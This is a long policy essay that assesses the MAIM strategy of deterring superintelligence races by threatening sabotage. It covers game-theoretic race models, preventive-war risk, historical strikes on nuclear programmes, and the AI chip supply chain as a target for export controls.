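Deterrence also requires that a state can do what it threatens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base MAIM on the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising project. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only slow the project down. Developers monitor a model closely during training and keep earlier copies, so if someone interferes, they can go back to a good copy and continue. An attack on hardware would have to reach many kinds of machines run by different organisations, and once the owners noticed, they could switch off the machines that had not yet been hit.

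His precedent is Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack to destroy machinery. It probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

Stuxnet is an imperfect comparison, partly because its makers wanted it to stay hidden, which limited how much it could break at once. Iran could also build more centrifuges itself, whereas a state that had to import its best AI chips might wait a long time to replace them. Stuxnet seems more relevant to covert interference than to an open attack on a few very large data centres.

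Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that open attacks would work either. Their commentary was published by RAND, an American research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Mazarr later restated the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney lists the counterargument that the compute used for AI is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. If so, a saboteur might not need to hit hundreds of targets. The RAND argument would become stronger if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

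A delay can still be useful, since setting the leader back six months removes a six-month lead. But the leader can sabotage the follower too, which leaves the gap about the same. Abecassis has seen this happen in two tabletop exercises in which participants play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

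Sabotage could also work by creating doubt. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American model during training, or just claim to have done so. The US armed forces might then be afraid to rely on the model, and a country can't gain a decisive advantage without using AI for military purposes.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be worthwhile without stopping superintelligence, as long as the threat steers a rival away from the riskiest methods, such as recursion, and makes it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. That is easier to believe than the claim that sabotage would stop a project, but it is a much more modest goal. They add that they do not expect any state to pursue dominance at all costs once it anticipates the full response.

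### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state may be able to sabotage its rival but be too afraid of retaliation to do it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's threats. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would have to consider whether an attack on an American AI project might count. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as proof that a vague threat can deter, but here it would deter the saboteur.

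The United States could deliberately increase this fear. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and hides how far its AI has progressed. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Current norms also favour the state that races, because training a model is a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms can change quickly once leaders understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology and need little persuading. This is convincing for the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, where norms against sabotage are already weak, but less so for a missile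 strike, which a political leader would have to order.

The RAND commentary adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may be able to block the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute that an attacker has to act in time.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja think most such comparisons are unhelpful because MAIM does not rely on retaliation.

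| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Absent: AI improves gradually | Recursion can be the line, and vague threats also deter |
| States can see an attack coming | Absent: a state may hide a project, or rivals may misjudge it | Any AI race has this problem, and inspections would reduce it |
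| The victim knows who attacked | Absent: AI attacks may be hard to trace | Sabotage can deter without attribution |
| Weapons survive a first strike | Uncertain | A state that acts first does not need to retaliate |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | Uncertain: a rival can rebuild or move a project | Sabotage is useful even if it does not stop the project |
| Weapons rarely escape control | Uncertain: AI might | This danger gives even allies a reason for concern |
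| Both sides understand the situation | Absent so far | Governments will learn as the stakes become clear |

Hendrycks and Khoja deal well with the third and fourth features, which matter mainly for retaliation. The other objections do not depend on the nuclear analogy. A state that plans to act first needs to recognise when to do so and to succeed, arguably even more than one that plans to retaliate.

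### Costs and gains

Abecassis's sixth condition is that the threat outweighs the prize. The following calculation uses invented numbers, and its letters are separate from those in the earlier formulas. Let *q* be the chance that a bid for superintelligence succeeds if nobody interferes, and *c* the chance that the other side carries out its threat. Let *s* be the share of the bid's chances that sabotage removes, *G* the value of the prize, and *P* any further punishment. Racing is then worth

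*q*(1 − *cs*)*G* − *cP*

If *q* = 0.4, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5 and *G* = 100, with no punishment, the threat lowers the chance of success from 40% to 30%, so racing is worth 30. If holding back is worth 20, the state still races, and denial alone fails to deter it. The other side would have to add a punishment *P* greater than 20 to bring the value of racing, 30 − 0.5*P*, below 20.

Sabotage could replace the punishment only if it were much more effective. If the other side carries out its threat only half the time, sabotage that always works lowers the value of racing only to 20, the same as holding back. Racing is also worth 20 if the threat is certain to be carried out but the sabotage removes only half the chance of success. If *c* and *s* both rise to 0.75, racing is worth 17.5, less than holding back, so denial works without any punishment.

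Abecassis thinks the stakes make this harder. If leaders believe they must choose between world dominance and subjugation, *G* might be 1,000, and the punishment would have to exceed 560. Wider hostilities, MAIM's top rung, could in principle be that severe, but a state is less likely to carry out a more extreme threat. With the original prize of 100, a punishment of 40 deters the rival if *c* stays at 0.5, since racing is then worth only 10. If the larger threat lowers *c* to 0.25, racing is worth 25 and the rival goes ahead. Abecassis also worries that relying on punishment would make MAIM more dangerous.

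What a state gains by holding back matters as much as the threat. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try to build advanced AI. In the example, if holding back is worth nothing, the punishment has to exceed 60 to deter the state. If the other side also agrees to stop, holding back is worth 35, and the threat of sabotage is enough by itself. MAIM looks most workable when it enforces a bargain that both states find tolerable, and weakest when one state threatens the other while racing ahead itself.

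The prize may also be smaller than many leaders think. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. Besides the familiar doubts about whether a lead would last and whether a disarming strike would work, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might steal the leading model. A smaller prize makes racing less attractive but also gives the other side less reason to risk sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM replied that the gap between the two countries' abilities is what matters, and that a recursion could widen it.

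The last condition is that leaders respond to costs and benefits. Abecassis thinks this condition could help MAIM, because a cautious government might hold back from a costly project that was likely to fail, even if the average payoff looked good. But fear of losing could also make leaders reckless. And where private companies develop AI, as in the United States, a government might leave them alone for fear of hurting its chances of winning.

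### An estimate

Delaney has tried to quantify this argument. He assumes that the United States leads and that China considers sabotage, then divides the argument into three premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. Delaney puts the probability of this at 70%. China follows American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that today's kind of language model will ever lead to superintelligence, so they could be taken by surprise. Mazarr similarly reports that most Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

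The second premise, given a 60% probability, is that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. China would have a reason to act because it could hardly trust an American promise not to use its dominance, which no outside pressure could enforce. But fear of escalation and the hope of catching up later might hold it back. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

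The third, also at 60%, is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He thinks most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But the United States might think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, the first two premises imply a 42% chance that sabotage causes such a delay; the 25% figure also requires the United States to give way. Neither figure fits very well with the best case for deterrence, in which the threat is so convincing that China never has to carry it out.

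The inputs are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by 10 percentage points would bring the total to 39%, and lowering each by 10 points would bring it to 15%. The inputs also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The estimate is more useful for locating disagreements than for its total. Someone who thinks the United States would certainly back down gets 42%, while someone who thinks China has only a one-in-five chance of acting gets about 8%.

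A six-month delay is also a low bar for a strategy that is supposed to hold until states can agree on something better. Delaney separately considers whether a regime could last for years without one country secretly breaking out, and thinks that depends mainly on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

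## Would threats and denial make war less likely or more likely?

A threat of sabotage that fails to stop a rival could still start a war, because a state that expects to be much weaker later has a reason to fight now. Political scientists call this the preventive motive. Suppose two states, one of them declining relative to the other, equally share something worth 100. If they fought today, the declining state would have a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 20 from the damage of war. Fighting is then worth 40 to the declining state, less than the 50 it already has. But if its rival is about to grow so strong that this chance will fall to 20%, fighting later would be worth nothing to the declining state, and the rival could take almost everything by threat alone. Attacking now, for an expected 40, then looks better than waiting.

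The war would leave the rising state with only 20, so both states would do better if it promised to keep the equal split. But nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell for the standard proof that such a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

MAIM turns this motive into policy. Mazarr thinks its worst fault is that it would commit both countries to a threat to start a war under ambiguous conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotaging a bid for total dominance is self-defence. Both sides are right in the example, because the declining state is in danger and the war still destroys 40 of the 100.

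### When leaders would be tempted to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), applies this logic to AGI. It uses four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the size, speed and duration of the expected shift in power; how well an attack would work; what the attacker would lose by it; and whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or extortion by it, is coming anyway.

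According to the study, leaders are most tempted to go to war when they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits for the first state to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to risk war.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's, and the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, includes the same finding. MAIM's proponents emphasise nearly the reverse danger, that states that are behind will attack the leader. The finding seems plausible because a state that already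 has AGI knows what AGI can do and may have better weapons as a result of having it, whereas a state trying to stop the first AGI has to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast.

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and Demelash at the other. Much of the disagreement is probably about how sudden the shift would be. Leaders will act on their beliefs about this, whether or not they are right. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's.

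Scepticism about superintelligence may therefore make preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues note that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have started such wars in the past, but they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That scepticism would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because convincing leaders that AGI is very powerful also gives them a reason to attack. A Washington think tank's recent proposal to rehearse strikes on Chinese data centres suggests that some American strategists already believe AGI is that powerful.

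Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other has, so a quick and fairly open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to cut corners on safety, and that a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Burdette and Demelash's framework supports Brundage's view of speed, since a rapid shift leaves less time to catch up. Kreps's case for openness seems stronger than her case for speed, and it doesn't depend on a fast race.

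### Three attacks on nuclear programmes, one of which never happened

In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China could test a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

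The United States did not delay China's nuclear program, and the catastrophe that some officials had feared did not follow. A State Department analyst had argued at the time that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much and that bombing would only delay the program. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Restraint did have a downside, because the Chinese bomb gave India a reason to develop its own.

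Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The reactor had not yet begun operating, and France never replaced it, so the raid closed off that route to plutonium. But Saddam Hussein then put many more people and much more money into a secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. Analysts still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

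In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States then bombed three of the sites, including the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to bomb grade. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were at war again.

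Both raids destroyed equipment but not the knowledge of how to rebuild it, and afterwards outsiders could see less of what remained. An attack on an AI project would probably have similar effects, because the researchers would still know their methods. But a large training run is harder to hide than a store of uranium, so a project that continued in secret might have to shrink.

The cases are a poor guide to how dangerous an attack would be today. Iraq in 1981, Iran in 2025 and China before its first test in 1964 had no nuclear weapons, whereas China now has hundreds and the United States has thousands. If American leaders hesitated to bomb China before that test, they have far more reason to hesitate now, which supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate.

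### Does a bigger catastrophe make states more careful?

Several researchers have tried to answer this with game theory. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to AGI, a larger possible disaster does nothing to restrain the racers. In his model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and the state gains *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, deploying first is worth

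*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

and coming second is worth

−(1 − *p*)*D*

The catastrophe is equally bad for both states, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*. With *I* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, the threshold is 20, whether *D* is 100 or 1,000.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, in which *p* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal. There a state that waits keeps the peace, which counts as zero, so a strike is worthwhile only if

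*V* > [*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*] / *p*

With the same numbers, the threshold is 120 when *D* is 100 and 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. Greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive, which is how mutual assured destruction is supposed to work.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If *V* is 50 and *D* is 100, deploying first is worth −35 and coming second is worth −50, so each state rushes to deploy a system it expects to do more harm than good. Both would get zero if neither deployed. The region grows as *D* grows, so in this model a frightening accident does not slow the race by itself. The race speeds up if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. Its threshold falls from 20 to 10 when *D* is 100, and when *D* is 1,000 it would deploy even a worthless system to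 keep its rival from going first.

The contrast with nuclear weapons comes from an assumption about what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case its rival also waits. In the AGI case its rival deploys, with the same risk of catastrophe. One can relax this by letting *r* be the probability that the rival deploys if the state holds back. The threshold for deploying first is then [*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*D*] / *p*, which gives the following values:

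| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Threshold when *D* = 100 | Threshold when *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

The size of the catastrophe stops mattering only when the rival is certain to go ahead. Even if the rival is 90% likely to go ahead, a tenfold increase in *D* makes the threshold four times as high. Tan's result therefore applies to the last stage of a race, when each side no longer expects the other to hold back, but it doesn't show that states must reach that stage.

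Tan's main remedy is to share the gains. In the example with *D* = 100, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of them would remove the incentive to deploy too early. He also proposes that developers post money they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate, but admits that no one could post enough to cover a global catastrophe. Monitoring helps while both sides are far from AGI, but it could backfire near the end, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

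Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start earlier, when each country is still choosing between careful and accelerated development. The first country to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either has accelerated, both pay a shared cost *c*. A careful country has a chance *x*, less than half, of beating a country that accelerates. Racing is then the best choice whatever the rival does if

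(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, each country expects 60 when both are careful, and a country that accelerates alone expects 76 − *c*. When *c* is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer that neither did. When *c* is above 16, neither gains by accelerating alone, so careful development by both is stable.

But it is also stable for both countries to race. A country whose rival has accelerated incurs *c* either way, and being careful only lowers its chance of winning, so the catastrophe cancels out as it does in Tan's model. The two models share the same algebra and differ mainly in what each country expects the other to do. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires a shared view of the risks and a way to verify what the rival is doing. They also assume that both countries see the same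 risks, which may not be true of the United States and China at present.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares racing to superintelligence with a moratorium on it. The paper assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing, and expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Which choice is rational depends on the size of that harm, how far ahead one country is, how much better the winner does than the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

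By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, assuming the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each country pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. Above that, it pauses even if its rival races. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the 1.6 threshold drops to about 0.8. Self-interest alone can therefore favour a pause.

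A large lead creates a different problem. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries follow the same policy, then at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it. A responsible leader would then have to worry about the follower, and Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely in that situation.

The case for a moratorium depends heavily on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 5% risk, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between evenly matched countries rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. In the model, a country that "pauses" can still win the race, but without any danger, so a pause is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a halt. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, but they rely mostly on Western polls, expert statements and new safety institutes, which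 are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would choose.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces must also accept that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. An informed state should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and should race only if it expects others to race.

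None of these formal models includes attacks on a rival, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. In its simplest version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. The chance of a sudden "wonder weapon" and the option of striking first both make this worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. A threat of sabotage is therefore more likely to keep the peace if both governments already fear the technology itself, but it adds to the pressure to act first if they fear only each other.

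### Chip denial and Taiwan

Withholding chips could reduce the danger that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely, because an American government with a monopoly on AGI might be less tempted to attack Chinese laboratories if it could slow them with export controls. But slowing China also worsens its prospects, and preventive war is more attractive to a state that expects its position to get worse.

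The standard warning is Japan in 1941. That summer the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off most of Japan's oil. With their navy running down its reserves, Japanese leaders chose to fight in December rather than wait and grow weaker. A chip embargo is a weaker provocation, because chips last for years instead of being used up like oil, and China makes some of its own. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts mostly expect the competition to be gradual and value wide use of AI as much as having the best model. A country that thinks this way has less reason to believe it must act before the controls weaken it. The controls could still affect the last of Burdette and Demelash's variables, by convincing Beijing that the United States means to keep China down whatever it does.

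This could matter most in Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China has little to gain by seizing the factories, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers and would probably stop working in a war. More worryingly, China might be content to see them stop. If export controls already keep China from buying the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less when the factories close, while American AI companies lose their main supplier. A Chinese leader who feared an American superintelligence could therefore see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to sabotage its development without attacking American territory.

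Even so, chips would be only one of many considerations. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, and a war would risk a direct fight with the United States. The argument is that chip denial removes one reason for China to hold back, which would matter most in a crisis that began over something else.

The TIME op-ed by MAIM's proponents calls America's reliance on Taiwanese chips "a glaring vulnerability" and recommends making more of them at home. That would take years. It would reduce what China could gain from a blockade, but it might also give America less reason to defend the island.

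### Strategies that rely less on threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's work, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to damage. Mazarr considers the last part the most important, and it includes dispersing and protecting data centres and improving cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training. He thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War, because it would make first strikes a standing policy, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful one.

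He assumes that superintelligence will come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single step will give a country total dominance. He acknowledges that a sudden threshold could undermine this assumption. If one appeared, a country that had followed his advice would have promised not to sabotage its rival and might find the rival's data centres too well protected to attack. His strategy therefore gives up the last-resort means of stopping a rival that MAIM is supposed to provide. It also tells both countries to keep up in AI, which does little to slow a race that might end in loss of control over AI.

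Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first in their AGI Rideout strategy, which seeks neither a decisive American lead nor control over the pace of development. Besides protecting its AI industry, the United States would develop defences against an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons, so that it could survive the arrival of AGI whoever got there first and keep as many options as possible afterwards. The strategy makes sense if a country can recover from coming second. Otherwise, the money might have been better spent on winning the race or preventing it.

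Burdette and Demelash also recommend resilience, in the form of dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, because it makes an attack less likely to work. But resilience does not reassure a rival who fears what the data centres will produce. Patell and Guest address this fear by asking how the United States could convince other nuclear powers that it would not threaten their survival, or "trample" them, even if AI gave it the ability.

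The obvious method is to promise restraint, but this might fail because a government that secretly wanted dominance could make the same promise and break it once it had the technology. The promise is credible only if the penalty for breaking it would outweigh the benefits of dominance, and damage to a country's reputation may be much too small a penalty. Even if today's leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, and having so much power could change anyone's aims.

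Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for an AI model's behaviour, and changing who in government can use the most powerful systems and how. They consider some stronger ideas speculative because these depend on technology that does not yet exist. Private companies build American AI, but the measures are aimed mainly at the government, partly because foreign rivals may see little difference between the two. For example, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

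Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure that the shift in power will happen. In the example of the declining state, war was worth 40 and the equal split was worth 50. If the shift is certain and being trampled is worth nothing, the state keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 20%. If it thinks the shift has a 50% chance of happening, it can tolerate a 40% chance that a dominant rival would trample it. If it thinks the shift has a 25% chance, it can tolerate 80%. An imperfect assurance might therefore be enough while leaders doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, but it would be harder to rely on as those doubts disappeared.

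Under this kind of restraint, the United States would give up the freedom to use a decisive advantage against its rivals but could still race to get one. Patell and Guest argue that this would serve American interests, because a war with another nuclear power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. A promise of restraint would do little to reassure a rival that feared an uncontrolled superintelligence, because it covers only what the American government would choose to do.

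## Why are chips the input that states try to control?

Threats and promises influence a rival only if it believes them, but withholding an input it needs works regardless, provided it can't get that input elsewhere. States can use four tests to choose which input to withhold: whether an AI project can do without it, how few suppliers it has, whether outsiders can count it, and how long it would take to replace.

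*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives similar reasons for focusing on compute. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their computing power is measurable, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people.

| Input | Can a leading AI project do without it? | Suppliers | Can outsiders count it? | Time to replace |
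|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No | One company makes nearly all the best ones | Yes, but less easily after sale | Years |
| Chipmaking machines | Not if it wants the best chips | One, for the most advanced type | Yes, they are few and huge | Many years |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Not if it wants the best chips | Three | Yes, at the factory | Years |
| Electricity | No | Every country has some | Yes | A few years for new plants |
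| Minerals | No, but it needs little | China refines most of several key ones | Poorly | Years for new mines and refineries |
| Data | No | Countless | No | Hours, if someone shares a copy |
| Researchers | Not yet | A few laboratories employ most of the best | Roughly | Years to train, weeks to hire |

Electricity is too widely available to control. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts before cooling, which any industrial country can provide. Minerals such as gallium have few refiners, but many other industries use them, and China is best placed to withhold them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that few people can advance the frontier of AI. But these researchers can change jobs or countries, and their ideas can spread even if they stay where they are.

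Chipmaking machines and HBM do at least as well on these tests as chips do, but restricting finished chips works faster. A country that can't buy new machines can keep using its old ones and importing chips, whereas a chip embargo limits the data centres it can build next year. Restrictions on machines and memory then make it harder for the country to produce its own chips. Governments that talk about controlling chips therefore usually try to control several parts of the supply chain at once.

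### How an AI chip is made

Chip production starts with design, which takes a year or longer for the most advanced chips, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by IAPS, an American think tank. The leading designers are American. Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at roughly 90%. The two figures measure different things, and probably differ mostly because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. China's Huawei, which has to use a separate manufacturing chain, supplied about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

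The designer sends its files to a factory, or fab, which builds the circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The fab prints the finest layers with an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The machine fires a laser at droplets of tin to produce light with a very short wavelength, and mirrors project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines, so the Dutch government could stop every new one from reaching a foreign buyer. Machines already in use would keep running, though they depend on ASML for parts and servicing.

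Almost all designers of leading AI chips use the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC earned 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of South Korea's Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Epoch AI estimates its share of advanced chips at about 90%. Most of TSMC's factories are still in Taiwan, though it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Finished chips ship about 16 weeks after their circuits leave the factory, so a stoppage at the factory would take roughly four months to affect deliveries.

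A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this problem with stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33%, and the American company Micron 18%. The South Korean government could therefore cut off about four-fifths of the supply. The United States can restrict Korean memory too. Its new export controls effectively closed the Chinese market to Samsung's HBM, after the company had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

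TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a shared layer of silicon wiring, a form of packaging called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). At the end of 2023, it could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month this way. Two years later, it could package 65,000 to 75,000. Its target is now 125,000 a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC.

Packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, when memory took its place. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Four American designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging (CoWoS) capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they couldn't do the same for packaging and memory because almost nobody else was buying them. A government that wants to slow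 AI without disrupting the market for phones and laptops can therefore target AI more precisely by restricting this memory and packaging than by restricting advanced wafers.

Last, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the chips into servers, along with networking and cooling equipment. These companies are Taiwanese, but they have factories in several countries, and other companies could take over much of the work. No government controls this step as firmly as the Netherlands controls EUV machines.

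The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could each, acting alone, disrupt the production of leading AI chips. The United States has the widest reach, because its rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. But disrupting production would hurt some of each country's own most valuable companies. If one leaves out state-owned firms, Asia's top three companies by market value are now TSMC and the two South Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. Disrupting production would also do little about chips that customers already have. Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips after they have been sold and distributed.

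### Chips and enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips from rogue actors. Both are physical goods that few producers can make. They also argue that compute largely determines how capable a model is, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. As evidence, they cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests.

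Chips would be much harder for inspectors to account for than uranium. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and almost all the buyers had lawful uses for them, such as answering customers' questions, recommending videos or developing drugs. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training would take about 11,600 chips for 100 days. An inventory that was 99.9% complete would miss 20,000 chips. Many of the chips sold so far are weaker than this, but knowing where most of them are still might not be enough.

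A chip is in some ways more like a centrifuge, because it can be used again and again, but it also becomes outdated. Epoch found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A country that stockpiled chips before an embargo would fall behind the frontier within a few years. But its old chips would still work, and as algorithms improved, it could use them to train models that had once needed the newest hardware. Obsolescence therefore helps an embargo keep a rival behind the frontier, but does much less to stop it from reaching any fixed level of ability.

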